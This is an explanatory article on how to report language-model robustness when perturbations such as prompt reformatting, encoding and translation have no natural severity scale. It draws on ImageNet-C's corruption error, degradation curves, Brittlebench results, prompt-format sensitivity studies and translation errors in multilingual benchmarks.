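# Reporting the Robustness of Language Models When Perturbations Have No Severity Scale

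## Perturbations, severity scales and the table of scores

Developers usually measure a language model's ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score depends on both the questions and how the tester writes them. A tester can reformat, encode or translate a question without changing the correct answer. Researchers call such changes perturbations, and they call a model robust if it answers correctly despite them.

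Here is one question in four forms. The answer is Mercury every time.

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
| Reformatted | QUESTION: which planet is closest to the Sun? ANSWER: |
| Re-encoded (each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet) | Juvpu cynarg vf pybfrfg gb gur Fha? |
| Translated into Spanish | ¿Qué planeta está más cerca del Sol? |

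A person who knows some astronomy and some Spanish would answer every form immediately except the coded one, which would take a minute with a pencil. A model may do better or worse than that on any of them, and nobody can tell which from its score on the original alone.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the relative stability of a target when someone intervenes on a modifier. Their account also includes a domain of interventions, since hardly anything stays stable under every possible change, and a tolerance, which is the amount of instability the user will accept. A hospital that uses a model to support clinical decisions can tolerate less instability than someone who uses one to catch emails from fraudulent academic publishers. For the planet question, the target is the correctness of the answer, the modifier is the form of the question, the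 domain is the list of forms the tester tried, and the tolerance is up to whoever relies on the answers. Simply claiming that a model "is robust" leaves out at least the domain and the tolerance.

Freiesleben and Grote add that robustness becomes harder to achieve as the changes in the domain become more significant. This presupposes a way to tell bigger changes from smaller ones. The amount of blur is an obvious measure for a blurred photograph, but the four forms above have no obvious equivalent. Most of the trouble in reporting robustness for language models comes from this lack.

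An *item* is one test question with its correct answer, before any change of form. The planet question is one item, however many ways a tester writes it. A *variant* is one specific way of presenting items, such as one prompt format, one encoding or one language. Variants that come from the same kind of change make up a *family*, so Spanish, Thai and Swahili versions all belong to the family of translations. If one variant can reasonably be called the unperturbed original, it is the *reference version*. Often there is no reference version. For example, twenty layouts of a multiple-choice question may all be equally ordinary, so calling one of them the original would be arbitrary.

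The *score table* for a model has a row for each item and a column for each variant. Each cell is 1 if the model answered that item correctly under that variant and 0 if it did not. A test with 500 items and 20 variants fills 10,000 cells per model, too many to read one by one, so evaluators summarise them, and their conclusions depend on how they do it.

### ImageNet-C, where severity exists

Computer vision faced the same task earlier, with the advantage that image corruptions could be graded by severity. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by algorithmically corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They used 15 types of corruption, including several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults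 such as JPEG compression artefacts. Each type has five levels of severity, which they describe as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing".

In the terms above, a photograph with its correct category is an item, fog at level 3 is a variant, fog is a family with five variants, and the clean photograph is the reference version. There are 75 damaged variants. Even a single variant is slightly random, because the algorithm draws a new fog cloud for every picture.

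To boil the 75 results down to one number, Hendrycks and Dietterich first compute a corruption error for each corruption. Write E(f, c, s) for the share of pictures that network f gets wrong under corruption c at level s. Then

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + E(f, c, 2) + … + E(f, c, 5)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + E(AlexNet, c, 2) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is used here only as a baseline. As an invented example, suppose a network gets 24, 32, 40, 48 and 56% of the pictures wrong at the five levels of some corruption, and AlexNet gets 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60% wrong. The sums are 200 and 250, so the network's corruption error is 200/250, or 80%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, scores 76.7 in the paper's results, with corruption errors from 57 for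 changes of brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur.

The division is there because corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog hides the object in a picture more often than extra brightness does, and a raw average of error rates would let the harder corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even an imaginary one that gets everything wrong, in which case the mCE is just the average error. That's right if all one wants is a common unit. It is less innocent when the mCE ranks models, because dividing by AlexNet's error also gives each corruption a weight. If AlexNet fails on 50% of brightened pictures and 90% of noisy ones, a network that cuts its own error by 9 points gains 18 points of corruption error on brightness and only 10 on noise. A different yardstick would give different weights, and two networks with close scores could change places. (The authors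 also define a relative version that first subtracts the error on clean pictures, a matter for the discussion of normalised drops.)

ImageNet-C is dated as a test of current vision models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge web image datasets developers now train on already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression damage, so good scores may reflect familiarity with the corruptions. Their replacement uses more unusual distortions but keeps the five severity levels.

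### What the levels make possible

When a perturbation has severity levels, a tester can plot accuracy against severity. The resulting degradation curve shows how a model fails, which an average does not show. Accuracy may decline gently from the start, or hold steady and then collapse. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that still draws on ImageNet-C, includes results for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP's accuracy drops visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise, but only from level 4 under shot noise, the graininess that comes from the discrete nature of light.

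The area under the curve also summarizes the whole range of severities in one number. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compute this area in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, using a continuous scale instead of five steps. Their scale is based on visual information fidelity, a formula that compares a damaged picture with its original and estimates how much of the visual information has survived. The amount of visual change, v, is one minus that value, with negative results set to zero. It runs from 0 for an intact picture to 1 for a picture with no visual information left. They corrupt pictures with randomly drawn settings, compute v for each, and work out the model's accuracy at each value of v. They then fit a smooth curve that can only fall as v grows and take the area under it from 0 to 1. The result is the model's average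 accuracy if every degree of visual change is equally likely.

Their measurements also show how much the results depend on where the levels sit. They cut the scale into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if at least 20 pictures fell into it. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they examined, the five levels covered between 33% of the scale (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). Under Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5, and two related networks rank differently depending on the score used. One has the higher accuracy on ImageNet-C, while the other has the larger area under the curve. The mCE sums over the levels, so their order doesn't affect it. But it does need the five levels to sample the range from mild to severe fairly, and by this measure they don't.

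The levels also allow a tolerance threshold, a point on the scale up to which the model must not get worse. Without a scale, nobody could set one. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases its thresholds on experiments in which about 2,000 people had to recognise cars in altered pictures. For artificial frost, it requires that a system's accuracy not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84, because people's accuracy did not suffer up to that point either. An engineer can check whether any system meets this requirement. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, 0.84 marks the edge of the domain, the range of changes that the system has to withstand, and the tolerance inside that range is zero, since no loss of accuracy is allowed.

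### What a severity scale must provide

A *severity scale* is an ordering of variants from mild to severe, fixed independently of the model under test. To support the curve, the area and the threshold across a benchmark, the scale must order variants within each family, make severities comparable between families, and not depend on the model. Severity scales for images meet these requirements less well than readers might assume from the numbering from 1 to 5.

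Order within a family means that level 4 of a corruption is a stronger change than level 3. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, checked this by applying ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for validation, to everyday photographs. They measured how far each level moves a picture from its original using PSNR, which works pixel by pixel; SSIM, which compares local structure; and LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference. Most corruptions get stronger from level to level on most measures. Elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, does not, and its level 2 is a much stronger change than its level 5 on all three measures. The order can also depend on the choice of measure. Glass blur gets steadily stronger through its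 five levels by LPIPS, but by SSIM its level 2 is slightly milder than its level 1.

Comparability between families requires "level 3" to mean roughly the same amount of change for fog as for blur. Without it, nobody can put two corruptions on one axis or say that a model copes better with one than with the other at equal strength. The same measurements suggest that the levels do not meet this requirement. Gaussian noise at level 1, its mildest, is about as strong as pixelation at level 5, its harshest, on all three measures. At level 3, fog is a far stronger change than Gaussian blur by SSIM but a weaker one by LPIPS. One remedy is to pick a single measure and tune the levels to it. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, did this for a set of corruptions that take the depth of the scene into account. Where a corruption had a counterpart in the older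 benchmark, they adjusted each level until the average SSIM was the same in both. Equal SSIM does not mean equal difficulty, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading any of their measures as a measure of difficulty. But the rule is public, and anyone can apply it again without a classifier.

The requirement that severity be independent of the model is the easiest to break without noticing. If "severe" means "the point where this model fails", then the model's curve falls by construction, and the claim that it withstands severe changes contradicts itself. Benchmark designers sometimes have decent reasons to tune severity to a model's errors. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built ten corruptions unlike those of ImageNet-C and chose the severities so that a standard network made about as many errors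 on the new set as on the old one (57.7% against 58.1%). They wanted to test whether special training methods carry over to unfamiliar corruptions, which required a new set that was not harder overall. Li and colleagues tuned their harshest level until either human observers or one particular vision model fell to chance, and spaced the other levels to give a gradual decline. Such a scale isn't circular for a different model, but it still reflects the tuning model's weaknesses, so a model with different weaknesses may do worse at level 2 than at level 4. The mCE has a milder form of this problem, because dividing by AlexNet's errors makes corruptions comparable but also makes the score depend on that network's particular pattern of mistakes.

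Photographs have an imperfect but usable severity scale, because a picture and its damaged copy are both grids of pixels, and a formula can measure the distance between them without using a classifier. Reformatting, re-encoding and translation have no agreed scale of this kind, for reasons given in the next section.

### Three models with the same average

Without a severity scale, the columns of a score table have no natural order. A tester may list Spanish before or after the shifted alphabet, and a sound summary must not depend on that choice. The degradation curve doesn't meet this condition because its shape changes with the order of the columns. The plain average meets it but can hide large differences between models. In an invented example, three models each answer the same 4 items under the same 4 variants, A to D, and each gets 12 of 16 answers right, or 75%.

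Model X misses a different item under each variant.

| Model X | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model Y is perfect under A, B and C and fails every item under D.

| Model Y | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
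| Item 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model Z misses item 4 under every variant and nothing else.

| Model Z | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the form of a question makes no difference to Z, which gets one question wrong in every form. Y's performance depends entirely on whether the user's questions are in form D. X does not do badly on any one variant or fail any item in every form, but it gets each item wrong in at least one form. Later sections summarise these three tables, each with a different measure or plot.

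## Why reformatting, re-encoding and translation resist a severity scale

Blur and noise destroy information in a picture, and the continuous scale of Shen and colleagues measures how much. The coded planet question loses no information, because moving each letter back 13 places recovers the original exactly. The reformatted question keeps all its words, and a good translation is still a question about the same fact. On a scale that measures lost information, all these variants therefore have a severity of about zero. Models still do worse on some of them than on others, presumably because they saw some forms more often in training. Training exposure is a fact about the model, so a scale that leaves the model out has little basis for ranking these variants.

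Human readers don't help much in ranking these changes by severity either. Hu and colleagues could take their thresholds from people looking at pictures of cars, since most people see cars about equally well. But readers of Spanish and readers of Thai would rank translations into those two languages in opposite orders. Hardly anyone can read Base64, which encodes any data in 64 ordinary characters, yet a simple program can decode it instantly.

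Evaluators can still try substitutes and hold them to the same three requirements as the image scales: order, comparability and independence from the model.

### Edits, edit distance and token count

The simplest candidate is the number of edits, such as one typo or five. A related measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Neither depends on a model, and both apply to any text. Starting from the original planet question, the edit distance is 19 for the reformatted version, 23 for the Spanish one and 28 for the coded one. A Chinese translation shares no character with the English question, so its distance is 35, which ranks it as a harsher change than the code. Edit distance is no better at ordering codes. Shifting each letter 12 places replaces the same 28 letters as shifting it 13 places, but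 a model has probably seen far more of the 13-place shift, which people have long used to hide spoilers online.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested how accuracy changes as the number of edits grows. Brittlebench is a tool from Meta that applies perturbations to existing benchmarks. The team added increasing numbers of typos, spaces, newlines or quotation marks to each prompt and ran two models with public weights, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. More typos nearly always lowered accuracy. The padding characters had irregular effects. Accuracy held steady or varied slightly as spaces and newlines increased, while large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops.

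Ten typos, ten newlines and ten quotation marks have different effects, so the number of edits fails as a common severity scale. Even for spaces alone or newlines alone, the count is a doubtful measure, since these curves give little reason to call twenty spaces more severe than ten. Unlike the other changes, typos remove information by replacing a right letter with a wrong one, which may be why they behave most like blur.

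Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, recorded strength more systematically. They label every variant with its family, its subtype, its strength and the place in the prompt where the change applies. Their strengths come in several units:

| Change | Strength |
|---|---|
| Extra spaces | Number added, up to 100 |
| Stray punctuation | Number of marks added, up to 20 |
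| Random capitals | Percentage of letters changed |
| Length | Multiple of the original, from 0.25 to 3 |
| Politeness | From −10 (insults) to +10 (elaborate thanks) |
| Question turned into a command | None |

They measured changes in the models' responses and internal states, not in accuracy, and tested the effect of strength on only one dataset. They found that the effects of spaces and capitals mostly grew with strength, but concluded that, across all the subtypes, effects "are not monotone". For capitals, most effects levelled off once about half the letters had changed. This makes some sense, because a question typed entirely in capitals has more changed letters than one that begins "WHo IS the rIChEST PeRson", but is more ordinary.

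Length raises a different problem, because a question can become shorter or longer. Changes in the same direction can be ordered, since tripling the length is a bigger change than doubling it. But comparing a shorter version with a longer one depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose one version is a quarter of the original length and another is three times as long. Measured as a fraction of the original length, the shorter version differs by 0.75 and the longer one by 2, so the longer one is the bigger change. Measured in halvings and doublings, the shorter version is 2 steps away and the longer one about 1.6, which reverses the order.

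Measuring severity by growth in token count has these faults too, and it also makes severity depend on the model under test. Tokens are the chunks, often words or parts of words, that a model's software splits text into before the model processes it. Models split text differently, so the same translation may double the count for one model and barely change it for another. A change that shortens the question would also get a negative severity.

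### Chains of format edits

Counting edits is a poor way to measure the severity of a change in prompt format. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models’ Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formats that differ in separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. In a task that asked for the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. They treat this as a single edit because the two separators change together. Many other single edits make hardly any difference.

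Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy moves steadily along a chain of three formats, each made by changing one element of the one before. If accuracy varied smoothly across formats, the middle format's accuracy would usually fall between the other two. Three unequal numbers can come in six orders, two of which are monotonic (steadily rising or falling), so 33.3% of triples would be monotonic by chance. They sampled 300 triples for each of 24 tasks and estimated each accuracy on 250 questions. The share of monotonic triples was 32.4% for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others.

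Part of this result may be noise. An accuracy measured on 250 questions can easily be off by three points, and about three quarters of single edits changed accuracy by less than five points under the same scoring rule. Reusing the same questions for every format reduces the noise but does not remove it. Still, a strong tendency should have raised the share at least somewhat above chance. It is also hard to say what the tendency would be, because replacing a colon with a dash and then the dash with a double bar does not move a prompt progressively further from anything.

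The experiment is from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, so its exact figures are out of date. *Brittlebench* reports newer results on a related question, and they show the same irregularity for padding characters but a clearer trend for typos.

### Perplexity, embeddings and language resources

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens of the text, each given the tokens before it, then

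perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n )

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Perplexity puts prompt formats, codes and languages on one axis, which counting edits does not do convincingly. However, the scale depends on a model. If the model under test computes the perplexity, "severe" just means "improbable under this model". If another model computes it, the scale reflects that model's training data. Perplexity can also rank perturbations within a family oddly, because a long run of identical spaces soon becomes predictable and lowers the average surprise per token.

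An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and embedding distance measures how far apart two such lists are. Developers often build embeddings so that texts with similar meanings are close together. An embedding that did this perfectly would put zero distance between all four forms of the planet question. Embedding distance is therefore better suited to checking that a variant has kept its meaning than to measuring the severity of a change. Omar and colleagues use a learned similarity score this way, keeping only prompts whose reworded variants all score above 0.85.

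A model's internal representations reflect the format of its prompt. Sclar and colleagues reduced LLaMA-2-7B's representations of prompts in ten formats to 100 numbers each, and a simple classifier could then identify the format with at least 98% accuracy in all 31 tasks. When they used only two numbers, the classifier's accuracy correlated moderately with the gap in scores between the best and worst formats (0.42 with one worked example in the prompt, 0.56 with five). Formats that are easier to tell apart inside the model therefore tend to have more unequal scores. But the correlation doesn't show which formats are harsher, and the measurements come from the model under test.

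The obvious way to rank translations by severity is by how well resourced each language is, for instance how much text in it exists online. Anyone can compute this without a model, and it gives a defensible order for languages with very different amounts of text, such as Spanish and Swahili. For closer pairs, the order can depend on whether one counts web pages, books or encyclopedia articles. The more relevant quantity is how much text in each language the developer included in the model's training data, which outsiders seldom know. Neither quantity applies to re-encodings, such as a shifted alphabet, or to formatting changes, such as a missing colon.

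### Several perturbations in sequence

A tester might instead count perturbations, assuming that two are worse than one. Romanou and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 8B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects. They applied perturbations in sequential pairs and found that the second usually lowered accuracy further and rarely restored it. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single perturbation did.

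The order in which the changes were applied also mattered. Suppose one change doubles every space in a question and another deletes one space from every gap between words. Doubling first gives back the original question, while deleting first runs all the words together and leaves no spaces to double. Romanou and colleagues made sure that the second change did not overwrite the first, and the order still changed the loss substantially. "Typos plus quotation marks" therefore describes two variants, and a severity scale that counts perturbations would rate them the same.

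Only a *partial order* remains, in which some pairs of variants can be ranked by severity and others can't. Typos followed by padding are a harsher change than typos alone, since the longer sequence contains the shorter one. But there is no basis for ranking typos against padding, or typos followed by padding against padding followed by typos.

Adding perturbations changes the input more, but it does not always make a given task harder. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested models that steer a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They applied six perturbations separately and then all together, from the same starting positions. For one model, OpenVLA-OFT, at the middle severity level, 13.75% of the 400 test cases failed under at least one perturbation alone but succeeded under all six together. Another 13.5% succeeded under each perturbation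 alone but failed under the combination. These two groups almost cancel in the average.

### The accuracy lost by a reference model

One candidate orders everything and puts all families in the same unit. Pick a reference model, measure how much accuracy it loses under each variant, and use the loss as severity. This would work if models failed on the same variants, because the order would then belong to the variants and not to the model that happened to measure them. The losses in *Brittlebench* suggest that they often don't:

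| Accuracy lost (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Typos and other word-level changes | 9.42 | 8.50 | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 14.78 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Padding characters | 21.61 | 16.47 | 1.87 | 0.77 |

Each figure is the loss under the worst perturbation in the group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures do not reflect its best performance.

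The rows run from mildest to harshest for Llama 3.1 8B. With that order as the severity scale, GPT-5's loss goes from 5.66 to 9.32, then to 4.75, and finally to 0.77 for padding, the highest "severity". The two models have different weaknesses, and padding is not one of GPT-5's, but a reader of that plot might conclude that GPT-5 copes best with the most severe perturbations. With GPT-5 as the reference, padding would become the mildest group and Llama would look fragile under mild changes. The method is circular because the choice of reference model determines the finding.

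Sclar and colleagues had measured the same disagreement among prompt formats. They took pairs of formats and measured how often the one that was worse for one model was also worse for another. Chance agreement would be 50%. LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B agreed on 55.9% of pairs, and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2 on 57.5%. Even Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version agreed on only 61.1%. If we ignore ties, these figures correspond to rank correlations between about 0.12 and 0.22, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because formats with nearly equal accuracy can swap places by chance.

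A tester could average the losses of many reference models to smooth out the quirks of each. The average would describe reasonably well which perturbations cause losses in models of that kind. It would still predict a new model's losses poorly if losses agree as weakly across individual models as they did across these, and the tester would have to update it as models change.

### What numerical parameters make possible

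Sawada and Kasahara's robot study shows what language perturbations lack. Five of its six perturbations have numerical parameters, such as the angle of the camera in degrees or its distance in centimetres. For each parameter the authors fix a unit σ and divide the change by it. Severity is then the length of the resulting vector:

u = change ÷ σ, and r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

For the camera, σ is 3.48 degrees for sideways rotation around the scene and 6.4 centimetres for distance. Rotating the camera by 10.44 degrees and changing its distance by 25.6 centimetres gives u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 4, so r = √(9 + 16) = 5. The benchmark's three levels are r = 2, 4 and 8. The units come from physical ranges, the spacing of the robot's starting positions and measured errors in its movements, not from the success rates of the models under test.

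The order within each family is therefore clear and does not depend on those models. Comparisons between families are weaker because they depend on the chosen units, and nobody can prove that r = 4 for lighting is as large a change as r = 4 for the camera.

The sixth perturbation rewrites the instruction. Sawada and Kasahara do not assign distances to these rewrites, calling language "categorical rather than metrically calibrated". Their mildest level changes vocabulary, the next adds changes to local structure, and the harshest adds changes to the whole sentence frame. This puts the three levels in order but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Sawada and Kasahara therefore limit their conclusions about graded strength to the five numerical perturbations.

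### One curve or several

Whether a proposed scale works across families is something a tester can check. Qin (2026), in *Validating Spectral Quality Measures as Proxies for Task Performance*, developed a suitable test for Raman spectroscopy, which identifies substances from the light they scatter. The test carries over to language models directly. For every variant, record its severity on the proposed scale and the accuracy the model loses. Fit one curve to all the variants together, requiring only that the predicted loss never falls as severity rises. Then fit a separate curve of the same kind for each family. Qin's *alignment gap* measures how much the separate curves improve the fit:

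gap = (squared error of the pooled curve − squared error of the separate curves) ÷ total squared variation of the losses

The invented losses below, in percentage points, use the number of edits as the proposed scale.

| | 1 edit | 5 edits | 10 edits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, typos | 2 | 6 | 10 | |
| Model P, quotation marks | 1 | 7 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Model Q, typos | 2 | 6 | 10 | |
| Model Q, quotation marks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |

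For Model Q, the pooled curve predicts the average loss at each count (1, 3 and 6 points), and its squared errors add up to 52. The separate curves fit perfectly and the total variation is 77.3, so the gap is 52 ÷ 77.3, or 0.67. Model P has a gap of only 0.02, so one curve describes both of its families, and ten edits cause nearly the same loss in each. A large gap like Model Q's means the families do not share the scale, though each may still have a usable scale of its own.

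A small gap is not enough by itself, because both fits can be bad. If the losses went from 10 to 6 to 2 in both families, the best curve that never falls would be flat at 6, so the gap would be zero even though the proposed scale would explain none of the variation. A tester should therefore also report how much of the variation the separate curves explain, and should test several strengths per family, since a curve through a single variant always fits perfectly.

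A scale chosen by this test can suit one model and fail for another with different training, as Qin found. For bacterial classifiers trained on clean spectra, with ten examples per class, one distance measure gave a gap of 0.046, compared with 0.16 for ordinary squared error. When Qin retrained the classifiers on damaged spectra, squared error gave the smaller gap. Language models also often differ in their training. A tester who tries a dozen scales and keeps the one with the smallest gap for one model has tuned severity to that model. A shared scale for language perturbations would have to pass the test for many models, including some that were not used to choose it.

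### Which families have an order

None of the candidates meets all three requirements, but some families do have an order of their own.

| Family | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Full | Each level can keep the earlier typos and add more, and accuracy mostly falls as they accumulate |
| Padding with one character | Full by amount, doubtful as severity | More spaces or newlines often do no further harm |
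| Changes of length or politeness | Partial | Each direction has an order, but nothing orders one direction against the other |
| Paraphrases | Partial | Versions that add further rewriting have an order, but unrelated rewordings do not |
| Combined perturbations | Partial | A longer sequence contains its shorter beginnings |
| Prompt formats | None | A dash is no further from a colon than a double bar is |
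| Encodings | None in general | Encoding a text twice goes further than encoding it once, but different codes have no order |
| Translations | None, or a few coarse groups | Counts of available text separate only languages that are far apart |

Where perturbations have a full or partial order of severity, evaluators should use it. For typos, they can plot the usual degradation curve against the number of typos per hundred characters. For combined perturbations, they can plot each chain separately, from the reference version to one change and then to two, and point out any model that recovers when the second change is added. They should not join the chains into a single axis, and should treat formats, codes and most translations as an unordered set.

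## Whether a perturbed question still tests the same ability

One score for an unordered set of variants makes sense only if all of them test the same ability. Evaluators usually claim this by calling their perturbations "semantics-preserving", but that phrase can cover three different properties:

- *Same answer*: the answer key is still right for the new version.
- *Same information*: the new version still contains everything needed to find the answer.
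- *No new skill*: answering the new version takes no ability that the original didn't.

| Change | Same answer | Same information | No new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon replaced by a dash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Shifted alphabet | Yes | Yes | No, the model must decode it |
| Translation | Usually | Usually | No, the model must know the language |

Even a separator can change a question's meaning, since a dash in front of a number looks like a minus sign. "Which planet has the smallest perihelion?" is a fair paraphrase of the planet question, and the answer is still Mercury, but answering it now requires knowing that perihelion means the point of an orbit closest to the Sun. Translation can break all three properties. A careless translator may change the answer or drop a detail, and some questions have different answers in different places. The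 number to dial for the police is 911 in the United States and 112 in Spain, so even a faithful Spanish translation may need a new answer key.

### Checking the answer and the information

Romanou and colleagues call a perturbation semantics-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. Their definition does not rule out questions that require new skills, so it would include the coded planet question. They acknowledge that two versions can look very different inside a model, but argue that this does not matter to a user who expects the same answer to both.

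They checked the four perturbations most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 examples of each perturbation on each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in all, and found five failures, so they report that 99.8% of judged cases kept the crucial information. The failures involved phrases such as "greater than", or small words such as "of" and "to" that expressed a relation between quantities.

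Three human experts also labelled 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and perturbation. They agreed with one another in 89.2% of cases and with GPT-5 in 94.0%. These rates are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.2%. Experts can disagree about an example only if at least one of them sees a problem, so about a tenth of the examples or more must have been flagged by at least one expert. And if GPT-5 flagged almost nothing but differed from the experts 6% of the time, the experts must have flagged about 6%. Unless their sample contained unusually many damaged questions, the 99.8% looks too high. A few per cent of damaged questions would matter, because the average losses under word-level changes were below 10%.

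GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Three experts rated their quality from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o also judged its own paraphrases, which is a reason to put more weight on the human ratings.

Sometimes the fault is in a template, the fixed wording that a tester wraps around every item, so it affects a whole column of the score table. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, filtered a public collection of human-written templates by hand. In one template, the model had to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the correct answer was "other location". That is the dataset's own label, but nobody could guess it without seeing the list of labels. Sadrieh removed such templates because they penalise every model, lower the worst-case scores and make models look more sensitive to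 wording than they are. He also removed templates that changed the task, such as one that turned a sentence-completion exercise into topic classification. This second check covers part of what Brittlebench's definition omits.

### When a language model does the rewriting

A rewrite can keep a question's meaning and still make it easier. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility because paraphrasing barely lowered the open-weight models' accuracy and occasionally raised it. These models may cope well with rewording, or GPT-4o may have rephrased the questions in the standardised language that models handle best. The paraphrases were not easier for every model, since GPT-5 lost accuracy on them.

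Translation provides more direct evidence. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models fine-tuned to choose among given options. The models answered the same items in English, in the benchmark's own human translation and in a translation by a language model. The benchmarks were Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, and XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

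| Accuracy (%) | English | Human translation | Language-model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |

On XNLI, the average loss outside English is 10.0 points with the human translations and 4.1 with the machine ones. On Belebele, the loss in Tamil fell from 15.3 points with the human translation to 6.2 with the machine one. Models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant on their own. The experiment covers only two benchmarks and one translating model, but it holds the items and the tested models fixed, which most comparisons of this kind don't.

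Du and colleagues suggest that the machine translations stay close to the English and are therefore easier for these models. They conclude that tests translated by language models understate how much performance drops outside English. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, because the human translations could also contain more mistakes.

### What a loss under translation can mean

Human translators can make mistakes that change a question's answer. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. One English question asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. In another, a price that was "5 less" became five times less. A model that reads the German correctly would be marked wrong on both.

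GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Peter and colleagues fixed scoring software that misread French number formats, which raised the French score by about 10 points, and corrected the questions, which raised it by another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

The 8.4 points may overstate the harm done by translation errors. Peter and colleagues looked for errors mainly in questions that most of the strong models had failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate those questions, and they retranslated or reworded them again if models still couldn't solve them. This process nearly guarantees that the final questions are solvable, and the new translations may also be easier in the way that Du and colleagues describe. The search can also miss errors. One German translation changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models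 inferred the intended day and answered correctly, so only a manual check caught the error.

Automatic checks can miss similar faults. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a Chinese version of a maths problem about vacant apartments whose official answer did not follow from the Chinese wording. A program that compared the numbers in the two versions missed the fault. A Chinese-speaking reviewer marked the model's answer wrong because it did not match the key, but judged that the model had solved the problem as worded.

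Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated on a larger scale how much translation errors lower accuracy. They used three English benchmarks translated into European languages by DeepL, a commercial translation system. Language models marked the translation errors, and eight other models answered the questions. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower when a translation contained at least one marked error, after controlling for the language, the benchmark, the model and whether the model had solved the English original. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of the translated cases, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points.

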